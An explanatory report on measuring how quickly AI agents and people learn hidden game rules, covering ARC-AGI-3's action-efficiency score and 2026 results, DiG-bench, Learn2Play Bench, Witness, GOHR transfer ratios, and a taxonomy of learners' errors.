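In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Each game has at least six levels. A learner could use less data, time or computation, or take less risk. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) combines all four into one measure, the number of actions, so that it can compare people with machines. Reasoning and the use of software tools do not count as actions.

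The number of actions is a reasonable measure of data and risk, since each action reveals something and may end in a loss. But it doesn't track computation well, because the amount of thinking an agent does before each action can vary widely.

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved. For each level, the human baseline h is the number of actions taken by a middling finisher, such as the third fastest of five. If the agent takes a actions, its score for the level is

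$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

With a baseline of 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%. The Foundation squares the ratio because a plain ratio would give 50% to an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person. The maximum score is 115%, which an agent reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. ARC Prize's documentation and the text of the Foundation's paper both give this maximum, but the formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%.

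Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, level l has weight l, and the game's score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\; \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

where k is the number of levels the agent completed, and a level it did not complete scores 0. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first four of five levels and needs twice as many actions on the last. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25)/15, or 75%. If the slow level had been the first, the score would have been 95%. An agent that never finishes the last level can score no more than 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

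RHAE therefore combines how many levels an agent completes with how few actions it takes. An agent could score 20% on a five-level game by clearing two levels at human speed and then getting stuck, or by clearing all five with 2.2 times the human number of actions. On the official leaderboard, the Foundation stops an agent at five times the human number of actions on a level, so the example with 100 actions could not occur there, and the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%.

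The action count also combines learning with execution. Suppose a level takes 20 actions for someone who already knows it, 50 for a person new to it, and 35 for an agent new to it. The person used 30 actions to learn how the level works and the agent used 15, half as many, but the agent's total is only 30% lower. The Foundation estimates the smallest number of actions needed for each level, so this subtraction is possible, but RHAE does not use that estimate.

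### Scores from March to December 2026

When ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March, it reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI. The 100% means people had solved every game, not that a typical person reaches the baseline throughout. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester's score at about 48% on the public games, based on the official records of play.

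Interpreting the scores that followed requires knowing which harness and which set of games were used. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. An adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Anyone can play the 25 public games, which the Foundation deliberately made easier. Official tests of commercial models use 55 semi-private games, and a contest uses another 55.

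ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* supplies the September results below, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, the latest ones.

| Date | Model | Games | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | 0.5% | |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Semi-private | 0.4% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
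| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | 81.2% | |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard column alone, the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about nine months, so better models account for much of the change. The same models scored higher in the adapted column, where they kept their earlier reasoning. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The old finding that machines need many more attempts than people no longer holds on these games for a model that keeps its earlier reasoning.

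The score is also capped at 100%, so an agent that just matches the baseline scores the same as one that needs half as many actions. Raw action counts show the difference. On the public games, Zeng and colleagues raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7% in Anthropic's own coding harness to 99.2% with Schema. With Schema, the agent used 57% as many actions as the human total across all 183 levels.

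Scores on public games need more careful interpretation than scores on private ones. To show this, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves, without learning anything. The number of runs also matters. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe an earlier result of 98.98%. They ran every game with one model, reran the games that scored below 80 with a stronger model, and kept the better score for each game. That figure excludes the actions from the discarded runs. The later score of 99.2% comes from a single model.

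The contest uses ARC Prize's most closely guarded games and requires entrants to publish their solutions. The winner scored 72.56%. The system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reached 75.56% on the leaderboard that entrants could see during the contest. It ran an open-source language model for nine hours on one graphics card with no internet access. Its agents made short batches of test moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, so everything the agents learned about a game was in those files and the model's context.

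Agents that learn by adjusting their weights during play took an early lead on this benchmark. StochasticGoose, a network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, won a trial contest in the summer of 2025. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games and completed 18 levels. The Foundation describes it as an informed search that tried as many actions as it could to find a winning combination by chance. This approach can clear levels, but it takes many actions, which RHAE penalises.

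### Fewer actions can also cost less

In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored higher at maximum reasoning effort than at medium effort, and the test cost less. It scored 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort, compared with 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort. At maximum effort, the model did more reasoning per action but needed far fewer actions, each of which requires another call to the model.

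In September 2026, people cost less per game than GPT-6 Astra but used more actions, so their ranking depended on which was measured. The model's run with the adapted harness at high effort cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The Foundation paid its testers $115 to $140 for a session in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved. That comes to between $13 and $21 per game, so the model cost roughly 16 to 27 times as much.

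### Equal step counts in DiG-bench

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) is a second test, made up of 70 text games. The games use short strings of characters so that a language model does not have to interpret a picture. Players can experiment in a separate mode whose steps do not count towards the level's limit, and the benchmark gives no credit for finishing quickly.

On the levels that both people and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed, the model took 46 steps on average and people took 49. The standard deviations, 63 and 78, were larger than the averages because most levels were short and a few were very long. A paired test found no significant difference (p = 0.15). At face value, this result suggests that the model learned as quickly as people did.

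But Gemini 3.1 Pro won only 18 of the 70 games, while at least one person won each of them on a first attempt. The average excludes levels that the model failed. Suppose a game has five easy levels, which both players clear in 20 steps each, and five hard ones, which the person clears in 100 steps each and the model fails after 150 steps each. The average over the levels that both cleared is 20 steps for each player. It leaves out the person's longer searches on the hard levels and the 750 steps the model spent failing them.

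Counting attempts only in successful searches can make the weaker learner look faster. Suppose an exit is behind one of ten doors. A player who tries the doors one by one until finding it needs 5.5 tries on average. A second player does the same but must stop after three tries. This player finds the exit only 30% of the time, but averages two tries when successful.

RHAE avoids this problem by scoring a failed level as 0, and Pulick and colleagues avoid it with their placeholder values. A report could also plot the share of all levels that each learner completes within 20 steps, 50 steps, 100 steps and so on. Failed levels would then lower the curve instead of being left out.

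The human players were also a selected group. Battleday and colleagues recruited them through academic contacts and puzzle-solving communities to confirm that the games were winnable, not to measure how people in general perform. The human result also pools everyone who played: at least one person won each of the 70 games. At least one of the eight models that played every game won 57 of them, and the strongest single model, Claude Opus 5, won 50.

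Later models fail less often, so fewer failures drop out. On the 21 public games, Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra won 19 in the basic harness at its highest reasoning effort and all 21 with Schema. At medium effort, Schema cut the number of lives lost from 96 to 34. Lost lives are closer than steps to the GOHR's count of errors, because a player loses a life by running out of steps or reaching a bad state. Across all effort settings, Schema also lowered the cost per cleared level from $4.00 to $3.40. It cost more than the basic harness on early levels and less on levels 9 to 14, as we would expect if the agent was reusing rules it had already worked out.

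### ARC-like games without the picture

People did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original ARC-AGI-3 games, where the model scored only 0.4%. To find out how much of that low score was due to the visual grid, Battleday and colleagues wrote text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. The model cleared every level of all five, averaging 29 steps per level compared with 47 for people. The medians were almost identical, at 24 for the model and 23 for people, so the difference in averages came from a minority of levels on which people took a long time.

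Here the model completed everything, so failures cannot have distorted the count, but some of the study's choices may have. Battleday and colleagues used the best human play and the best model run for each game, and they combined model runs from two harnesses. Some of the original puzzles are spatial, so the text versions could not reproduce their logic exactly. Translating them may have removed some of what made them hard to learn.

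The text versions suggest that reading the grid was a large part of the early difficulty. But in the Foundation's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers changed the harness but not the grid's format, so the model must have been able to read that grid. In another game, it scored 0% with either harness. OpenAI's results suggest that lost memory caused much of the trouble. These explanations can all be true of different games. Each implies that the scores of early 2026 understated how efficiently the models could infer rules, because many of the extra actions had other causes.

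### Learning curves over repeated games

ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench count the steps in a first encounter, while *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a learner improves by replaying the same game. Its 20 text games have hidden rules that often contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work does not. Learners play most of the games for five episodes and the five hardest for ten, and the hard games get triple weight in the averages.

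Li and colleagues paid 21 to 30 college students to play each game, with extra rewards for the highest scores. The students could not use code or AI tools. Each agent played every game in three separate trials, with no memory carried between them.

The table gives four measures, scaled so that 100 is a reference score, which in most games is the best possible. The peak is the learner's best episode, and the average is over all episodes. The gain is the difference in score between the last few episodes and the first few, and the slope is the average improvement per episode. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness, and OpenCode is an open-source one.

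| Learner | Peak | Average | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best student on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Five best students on each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory between episodes | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 | −1.08 |
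| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the top human players reached higher peaks than any agent. Their "best student" combines the highest scorers from each game, each picked from more than 20 people, whereas an agent's peak is an average over its three trials. If 25 people differ only by chance and their scores follow a bell curve, the best will on average score about two standard deviations above the mean. Picking the highest scorer also raises the slope, because it favours players who had one outstanding episode, often a late one. The agents held on to their gains better. The best students' peak was 31 points above their own average, compared with under 20 points for Opus 5 in Claude Code.

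The result reverses when the comparison is with all students, as Opus 5 in Claude Code had nearly twice their average peak and more than twice their gain. Some students may have completed fewer episodes than the agents, which would lower their peak, but this is unlikely to explain a 38-point difference.

Opus 5 without memory started each episode with no information from earlier ones, and its scores did not improve. Its average was still higher than the students' 31.2, so a high score on an unfamiliar game can reflect good guesses and careful play within one episode. The gain and the slope are better evidence of learning from experience. On those measures, the students did better than the agent without memory and worse than the strongest agents with memory.

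Ranking the models by total cost again gives a different order from ranking them by unit price. In OpenCode, Kimi K3 costs more per token (the unit of text used for billing) than Claude Sonnet 5, but it cost less to run because it used 0.56 million tokens per episode instead of 0.73 million. Its peak was also higher, at 68.5 compared with 55.9.

### What the counts say about each kind of agent

Agents that start from random weights still need more attempts than people. Even with the better of two encodings for each rule, Mathew and colleagues' agents took 14 to 53 boards to learn the quadrant, shape, colour and clockwise rules. In a separate study, the people who mastered similar rules did so within seven boards. The two studies used different standards of mastery, so these figures allow only a rough comparison.

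The best evidence on meta-trained agents still comes from AdA, which learned new tasks about as quickly as people did. EMPA was similarly fast because its designers wrote the useful assumptions in by hand.

In March 2026, language-model agents could hardly play ARC-AGI-3. By September, the best of them needed fewer actions than the median human tester on nearly every level, provided that the harness preserved their reasoning. On Learn2Play Bench, they learned more over repeated episodes than the average student did. On DiG-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro took about as many steps as people, counting only the levels it could complete. All of these tests used new games with their own rules, and none compared people and current language models on the same set of GOHR rules.

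### Whether to charge for past training

These counts leave out nearly all of a language model's experience, so it is natural to ask whether they should include its training.

If a language model's training should count toward its total experience, so should a person's life before the experiment. A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience, more than 120 times the 926 hours that DQN spent on one Atari game. Most of those hours have nothing to do with video games, but Dubey and colleagues showed that players rely heavily on this prior experience. Much of a language model's training is just as unrelated to any particular puzzle, and nobody has a good way to determine which part of either history is relevant.

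The case for counting earlier training against a model is strongest when that training resembles the test. Battleday and colleagues suspect that recent models do well on short games because their developers trained them on many similar environments. The Foundation found a more direct sign of such training when it tested a Gemini 3 model on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of grid puzzles. The model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt didn't mention. A model that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles may need few attempts on the next one, but it did much of its learning before the count began.

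ARC Prize makes past experience less useful instead of trying to measure it. Its designers avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, keep most of the games private, and make the private games differ from the public ones. This limits what a learner can have memorised, but it cannot remove the general puzzle-solving skill that both people and language models bring.

For someone with many rules to learn, the charge can be spread over all of them. If training takes T episodes and each new rule then takes m more, the cost per rule over N rules is

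$$\frac{T}{N} + m$$

Suppose a designer meta-trains an agent on a million boards (T), after which it learns each new rule in 3. Its total, including training, equals that of an agent that starts from random weights and needs 403 boards per rule after 2,500 rules. It takes about 59,000 rules to equal the total of the object-centric agent, which needs 20 boards per rule. Someone who uses a language model that a company has already trained doesn't have to supply the training experience, and pays for only a share of it through the price of each call. For that user, only the attempts still to come matter. A researcher who wants to know whether one method learns more from its experience than another has to include T, and no one outside the companies knows T for today's language models.

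## What carries over to new boards and new rules

Training an agent on many rules reduces the training needed for each one only if what it learned earlier helps with later tasks. Researchers test this in three ways, and an agent can pass one test and fail another. To test generalisation, they keep the rule and change the boards, for example by putting pieces in cells that stayed empty throughout training. To test transfer, they change the rule, say from clockwise to counterclockwise, and check whether the agent learns the new one faster than an agent starting from random weights would. They can also combine two rules the agent learned separately into a compound rule, to see whether it can use both parts together.

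### Training on half the board

Mathew and colleagues trained agents with cell maps on boards that used only half the cells, laid out like the white squares of a checkerboard. They then tested the agents on the full board, with at least one piece in an unfamiliar cell.

On familiar cells, the game rejected about 25% to 35% of the agents' moves. On the full board, it rejected 55% to 75% under most rules, and more than 80% under two quadrant rules and two reading-order rules. Mathew and colleagues elsewhere count a rule as learned only when the error rate is 25% or less, so even the results on familiar cells are poor.

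Some of these agents did worse than chance. A player who guesses at random under Quadrant Nearby has 75% of moves refused. If the pieces must leave in reading order but may go into any bucket, only one piece can move at a time. A guesser then needs an average of 9 tries for the first piece, 8 for the next and so on. Clearing nine pieces takes 45 moves on average, of which 36, or 80%, are refused. Adding the nearest-bucket requirement raises the figure to 95%. An error rate above 80% is therefore worse than guessing on the quadrant rules and no better than guessing on the plain reading-order rule.

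The encoding explains how this can happen. During training, the inputs for the unused cells were always 0, so the weights attached to them did not change. The mask also prevented the agent from choosing any action in those cells. When a piece appears in one of them, the bucket the agent ranks highest depends on its random starting weights and on changes made for other cells, so it is likely to be wrong about three times in four. Because the input leaves out refused moves, the agent may then try the same wrong bucket many times, whereas a random guesser would soon try another.

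Mathew and colleagues conclude that the agents relied on patterns tied to particular cells. The agents could hardly have done anything else with this encoding, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning in general fails to generalise.

Nobody has given people the checkerboard test, but everyone in the 2022 experiment who made ten correct moves in a row had carried the rule over to a new random board.

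### From nine pieces to sixteen

Mathew and colleagues also trained the agents with object lists on boards with 9 pieces and tested them on boards with 16. Errors rose only modestly on rules that assign each shape or colour to a bucket, but often rose much more on rules about the order in which pieces leave.

Some of that contrast comes from the boards themselves, since ordering rules are harder on a crowded board even for a player who has learned nothing and is only guessing. A guesser fails 75% of the time on a shape rule however many pieces there are. Under the plain reading-order rule, the guesser's error rate rises from 80% with 9 pieces to 88% with 16, because there are more wrong pieces to pick.

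The results for the two encodings cannot be ranked because the agents with cell maps were tested on new cells and the agents with object lists were tested on more pieces. Swapping the tests might change the comparison. A checkerboard includes every row and column, so an agent with object lists would already have seen the row and column numbers of any unfamiliar cell. An agent with cell maps has an input for each of the 36 cells, so it would not need new inputs to handle 16 pieces.

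### New layouts for a language model

*Witness* includes a similar test for a language model. In its games, the player draws a path from a start to a goal on a grid and submits it. Hidden rules determine whether the path is valid, and if it isn't, the game highlights the cells that broke a rule. The model was Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that *Witness* trained by reinforcement learning on 22 such games.

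Four of the training games had a second set of levels with the same rules but different boards, which the model never saw in training. The table shows the average number of levels the model completed across those four games.

| Rounds of training | Levels completed, trained boards | Levels completed, unseen boards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Both the improvement and the later decline carried over almost completely to the unseen boards, so the model had not simply memorised solutions to particular boards. However, most of the average gain after ten rounds came from a single game.

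### Learning a rule or learning its statistics

An agent can do well on unseen boards without having learned the rule, if it has learned statistical patterns that usually accompany the rule. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment to distinguish learning the rule from learning those patterns.

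The player sees a 7 by 7 grid of covered tiles with one red tile showing, and tries to uncover all the other red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. The red tiles form a pattern that follows one of eight rules. For example, the pattern may be symmetrical, form a rectangle or contain two copies of the same shape.

For each rule, Kumar and colleagues also made control boards, which they call metamers, after the term in vision science for colours that look identical but differ physically. They trained a network to predict the colour of any tile from the other 48. They then took a random board and recoloured its tiles one at a time, choosing red or blue with the probability the network gave, and repeated this for 20 passes over the board. The finished boards had about as many red tiles as the boards generated from the rule, and neighbouring tiles matched about as often, but no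 rule had generated them. The match was close for every rule except symmetry and pyramid, which each differed on one of the measures.

The 2022 preprint by Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, which has the same title, reports that they recruited 800 people, 50 for each of the 16 sets of boards, and that each person played 24 boards. The agents were recurrent networks, meta-trained in much the same way as RL² agents. Each agent practised for two million episodes on one set of boards and then played new boards from the same set, while the people had no practice. Kumar and colleagues scored every player against a simple strategy of clicking at random next to known red tiles.

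People did better on the boards that followed a rule than on the controls, while the agents did slightly better on the controls. People beat the agents on seven of the eight rules, all except the cross. On the controls, the agents did significantly better than people in seven of the eight sets, but the difference was not significant when Kumar and colleagues pooled all eight (p = 0.34).

The players' choices on half-finished boards suggest why. On symmetrical patterns, the agent tended to click a tile that had to be blue by symmetry, while most people clicked one that had to be red. When the pattern contained a copy of a shape, half the people clicked a tile that had to belong to the copy, but the agent did not click near it.

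The exceptions were symmetry, where people did no better than on its controls, and rectangles and crosses, where the agents did better than on the matching controls. Kumar and colleagues also trained three other kinds of network, including a transformer, for eight million episodes each, and all three did better on the controls overall.

The comparison between people and agents on the control boards is the weakest part of the evidence. The agents had practised on millions of these boards, whereas people were seeing such patterns for the first time. A neural network also generated the control boards, so they may contain regularities that neural networks learn easily. Comparing each group's own results on the two kinds of board is more convincing. The agents had practised equally on both kinds and did no better overall on boards with a rule, while people did much better on those boards without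 any practice.

Changing what the agents learn from can narrow this difference. In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022), agents developed more human-like preferences when they also learned to reproduce either short programs for drawing the patterns or people's verbal descriptions of them. Today's language models have learned from vast numbers of descriptions and programs, so a result for networks trained only on tiles may not apply to them.

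### The transfer ratio

To measure the effect of one rule on learning another, Mathew and colleagues compare two agents on the new rule. One has already trained on an earlier rule, and the other starts from random weights. The transfer ratio divides the number of moves the pretrained agent needs by the number the other agent needs:

$$T = \frac{M^*_{\text{after pretraining}}}{M^*_{\text{from scratch}}}$$

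M* is the median number of moves before the first streak of correct moves. A ratio of 0.5 means that the earlier training halved the moves needed to learn the new rule, a ratio of 1 means that it made no difference, and a ratio of 3 means that it tripled them. The ratio does not count the moves spent on the earlier rule.

For each pair of simple rules, Mathew and colleagues trained five agents on the earlier rule, then started three runs on the new rule from each agent. The resulting 15 runs are not independent, because the three runs from each agent share its peculiarities. If half of the variation between runs comes from the starting agent, the 15 runs are about as informative as seven or eight independent ones.

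### One simple rule after another

The 13 simple rules belonged to four families: rules about bucket order, rules about quadrants, rules that assign shapes or colours to buckets, and rules about reading order. With object lists, training on one rule generally helped with others in its family and often hindered learning rules in other families. Training on bucket-order rules tended to slow later learning of shape and colour rules, and vice versa.

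Earlier training within a family of rules helped the agents even though rules in a family can contradict each other. One colour rule sends red, blue, black and yellow pieces to buckets 0, 1, 2 and 3. Another swaps red with blue and black with yellow, so an agent that kept following the first rule would have every move refused. Earlier training on colour rules still sped up learning. The same is true of the clockwise and counterclockwise rules. The agents must have kept something more general than a specific assignment of pieces to buckets, perhaps a habit of using each piece's colour, or the last bucket, to choose the next bucket.

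The results with cell maps were much less consistent. Training on either of the two shape rules helped agents learn the other, but the effect of training on other rules often depended on which of the five pretrained agents Mathew and colleagues used. Results for Clockwise were the most erratic. In some cases, agents already trained on Clockwise took longer to learn it again than agents starting from random weights.

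Mathew and colleagues also grouped the rules in two ways, by how earlier training affected learning them and by how learning them affected later learning. They compared the two groupings on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The index was 0.63 for object lists and 0.17 for cell maps. These figures are rough because the researchers did not test every pair of rules and used averages to fill the gaps.

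### A compound rule after its parts

For the compound tests, the agents trained on two simple rules in turn and then on a rule that combined two. Whenever the rule changed, Mathew and colleagues raised the share of random moves back to its starting level so that the agents would not just repeat what had worked before.

One compound rule combines the plain reading-order rule with Quadrant Nearby, so the player must clear the pieces in reading order and put each into the nearest bucket. The other assigns each colour to a bucket and requires the player to fill the buckets clockwise, so a red piece must go first, followed by blue, black and yellow.

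| Compound rule | Earlier training | Ratio, cell maps | Ratio, object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading order, nearest bucket | Both parts | Mostly close to 1 | About 0.2 |
| Colours clockwise | Both parts | Well below 1 | About 0.5 |
| Colours clockwise | Colour part only | About 0.13 | Below 1 |
| Colours clockwise | Clockwise part only | Below 1 | Above 1.7 |
| Colours clockwise | Reading order or Quadrant Nearby, then the clockwise part | | Above 2 |
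| Colours clockwise | Unrelated rules only | Mostly 1.2 to 1.8 | Above 3 in several cases |

The ratio of 0.2 is a large gain, but the gain shrinks once the earlier training is counted. An agent with object lists needed 2,478 moves to learn the first compound rule from scratch, so 0.2 corresponds to about 500 moves. Learning the parts separately took 689 and 667 moves, which brings the total to about 1,850. Measured in boards, the parts took 74 and 33, compared with 149 for the whole rule. Mathew and colleagues also continued training on each part until the error rate had stayed low for several boards, so there may have been little or no overall saving. Learning the parts first is worthwhile mainly if the agent needs them anyway or can reuse them in several compound rules.

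The effects of the two parts of the colours-clockwise rule are difficult to explain. An agent that knows the colour part can choose the right bucket for any piece but doesn't know which colour comes next. An agent that knows the clockwise part knows which bucket comes next but not which colour it will accept. In both cases, about one piece in four on a random board will work, compared with one move in sixteen for an agent that knows neither part. The two parts should therefore be about equally useful, yet with object lists the colour part helped performance and the clockwise part hurt it. The agent's knowledge of the rule can't explain this difference, so the cause must be how training had shaped the network.

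Mathew and colleagues conclude that object lists produce stronger transfer, both helpful and harmful. Their figures support this for harmful transfer, but the lowest ratio they give, 0.13, came from an agent with cell maps. A low ratio also doesn't mean that an agent learns quickly. On a similar rule, which assigns the colours to buckets in a different fixed order, agents starting from scratch needed 28,112 moves with cell maps and 1,816 with object lists. Even with a ratio of 0.13, the agent with cell maps would need about 3,650 moves, twice as many as the agent with object lists needs from scratch.

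Learning several unrelated rules first, including a colour rule and the counterclockwise rule, made it easier for agents with object lists to learn the reading-order compound. Only two compound rules were tested, so it is too early to predict which earlier rules will help.

Meta-training is another way to prepare an agent for new combinations. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) describes an experiment, adapted from one with people, in which a network learned about a list of colours and a list of animals, then had to identify a combination it had not seen, such as a green giraffe. It succeeded after training on 12,000 similar tasks. The network learned to combine parts in general, whereas the GOHR agents learned only the particular parts they trained on.

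### The missing data on people

There are no human figures to compare with these transfer ratios. Pulick and colleagues planned to use their participants' second and third rules to study transfer later, but no published study has reported those results.

The researchers have said little about transfer in people, and their statements are inconsistent. In June 2026, Gallos stated that transfer effects "act differently" in people and AI, but gave no figures. Two months later, Mathew and colleagues wrote that related tasks showed stronger transfer in both. Their own analysis of human play tests whether a player's sequence of successes and failures shows that a bot was helping, and does not measure transfer.

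People may recover faster than the GOHR agents from an unrelated rule. In Collins and Frank's model, a person who starts a new set of rules leaves the old set intact. The GOHR agents have a single set of weights, so they have to learn a new rule by changing the weights that produced the old behaviour. But Wason's students often kept testing a rejected rule, so people can also be slow to abandon one.

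### New rule elements for a language model

*Witness* tested whether reinforcement learning on some hidden rules helps a language model with others. Its games are built from primitives, which are basic constraints on the path. Four of the public test games combined primitives from the training games in new ways, and another four used primitives absent from training. Seventeen private games also used new rules.

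The model earned 1 point for each level it solved and 0.5 points for finishing all ten levels of a game, and it lost 0.005 points for each call. It received no reward for stating the rule correctly.

The model improved on both groups of public games. It started near zero on the new primitives and higher on the new combinations, but reached similar scores on both by the end of training. On the private games, its score on the human-efficiency measure for the first five levels rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67. A smaller model with 9 billion parameters did not improve under the same training.

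The training improved the model on unfamiliar rules, but it still failed 93% of the levels. *Witness* switched off the model's extended reasoning for this comparison to keep the runs short. With reasoning on, the same model scored 6.4 on the private games without this training, so extended reasoning helped at least as much as the training did.

The model may also have become better at using rules rather than finding them. *Witness* checked this on the eight public games by putting the true rules in the prompt, as it did with Opus-5.

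| Model | Score without the rules | Score with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| After ten rounds of training | 15.9 | 47.7 |

Before training, the model could make little use of the rules even when given them. After training, it solved all five levels in 31 of 40 runs with the rules and in 7 of 40 without them. It had therefore mostly learned to turn a known rule into a valid path. This ability would raise its score on any path puzzle, including one with new primitives, even if it were no better at working out the rule.

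Tests outside the path puzzles give some evidence that discovery improved too. With reasoning on, the trained model gained 4.1 percentage points on average across four other benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 6.2. The clearest gains were 4.8 points on decoding invented ciphers and 2.3 points on choosing experiments that eliminate wrong hypotheses. It also gained 3.4 points on discovering physical laws, but the confidence interval for that gain extended down to zero.

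The fourth benchmark was a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task, scored by how often the model chose a test that did not fit its own hypothesis. The trained model did this 6.1 points more often, but the interval for the difference included zero. *Witness* had also tried to reward hypothesis testing directly, by giving extra credit to moves that introduced a hypothesis the model still held at the end of a successful game. This worked no better than giving every move the same credit, probably because the model can also hold a wrong hypothesis until the end of a game.

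## The kinds of mistakes each learner makes

Two learners with the same score may have failed for different reasons. On the private games of *Witness*, where a run ends at the first level the model cannot solve, Opus-5 solved 405 of 1,700 levels and GPT-6-Astra-Pro solved 399. But GPT-6-Astra-Pro finished 10 of its 85 runs, while Opus-5 finished 2. In their unfinished runs, GPT-6-Astra-Pro solved an average of 2.7 levels and Opus-5 solved 4.4.

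The same thing can happen on a single GOHR board. Suppose three players each make three errors under Shape Match. The first tries a circle in all three wrong buckets before finding the right one. The second believes that red pieces go in the top left and puts three red pieces there, none of them a star. The third knows the rule but clicks the wrong bucket three times by accident. Each player's total reward is −3, but on the next board the first will place circles correctly, while the second may well repeat the same errors. The third will keep slipping occasionally, however long the game lasts.

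### Five causes of error

Some refused moves are unavoidable during learning. Even an ideal learner who knows that each shape has its own bucket makes three errors on average while finding out which bucket each shape goes in. The table sorts the remaining errors by cause.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Sign in the record of play |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The learner never makes the moves that would separate the possible rules | Several rules still fit all the feedback |
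| Wrong inference | The feedback points to one rule, but the learner adopts another | The new rule conflicts with earlier feedback |
| Keeping a refuted rule | Feedback contradicts the learner's rule, but the learner goes on using it | The same kind of move keeps failing |
| Forgetting | The learner loses feedback or a rule that it once had | Moves that used to be right become wrong |
| Poor execution | The learner knows the rule but does not act on it | Errors remain after the learner has stated the rule or been given it |

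The cause of a mistake is not always clear from a record of the player's moves. A player who repeats a refused move may have forgotten that it was refused or may be unwilling to drop a favourite idea. Showing players a log of their past moves would help to distinguish these causes, since it should prevent the forgetting but not the unwillingness. The 2022 experiment had no such log, so its data cannot show which cause was responsible.

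### People: old rules, slips and abandoned tests

The standard test of whether people drop a refuted rule is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which David Grant and Esta Berg published in 1948. The four key cards show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles respectively. The participant places each further card under one of them and hears only "right" or "wrong". At first the cards must match by colour. After ten correct cards in a row, the experimenter switches the rule to shape without announcing it, and later to number.

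In this test, the choice of pile can reveal which rule the participant is using. For example, a card with three red stars might appear after the rule switches from colour to shape. A participant who puts it under the red triangle is still sorting by colour, which psychologists call a perseverative error. Putting it under the three yellow crosses suggests that the participant is looking for a new rule and trying number before shape. The blue circles don't match the card in colour, shape or number, so choosing them looks like a slip or a blind guess.

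The first perseverative error after a switch is unavoidable, because the participant cannot yet know that the rule has changed. Healthy adults usually abandon the old rule after a few such errors. In 1963 Brenda Milner reported that patients who had lost part of the frontal lobes in surgery for epilepsy kept using the old rule far longer than patients who had operations elsewhere in the brain.

Lapses are slips by someone who knows the rule, and researchers usually model them as a small, constant chance of error on every move. Even a small chance matters when the standard of mastery is strict. A person who slips on 5% of moves gets through ten moves without a slip only 60% of the time. Over 150 nine-piece boards, that person would make about 70 errors and fail the standard Pulick and colleagues set for their algorithms, which allowed three errors.

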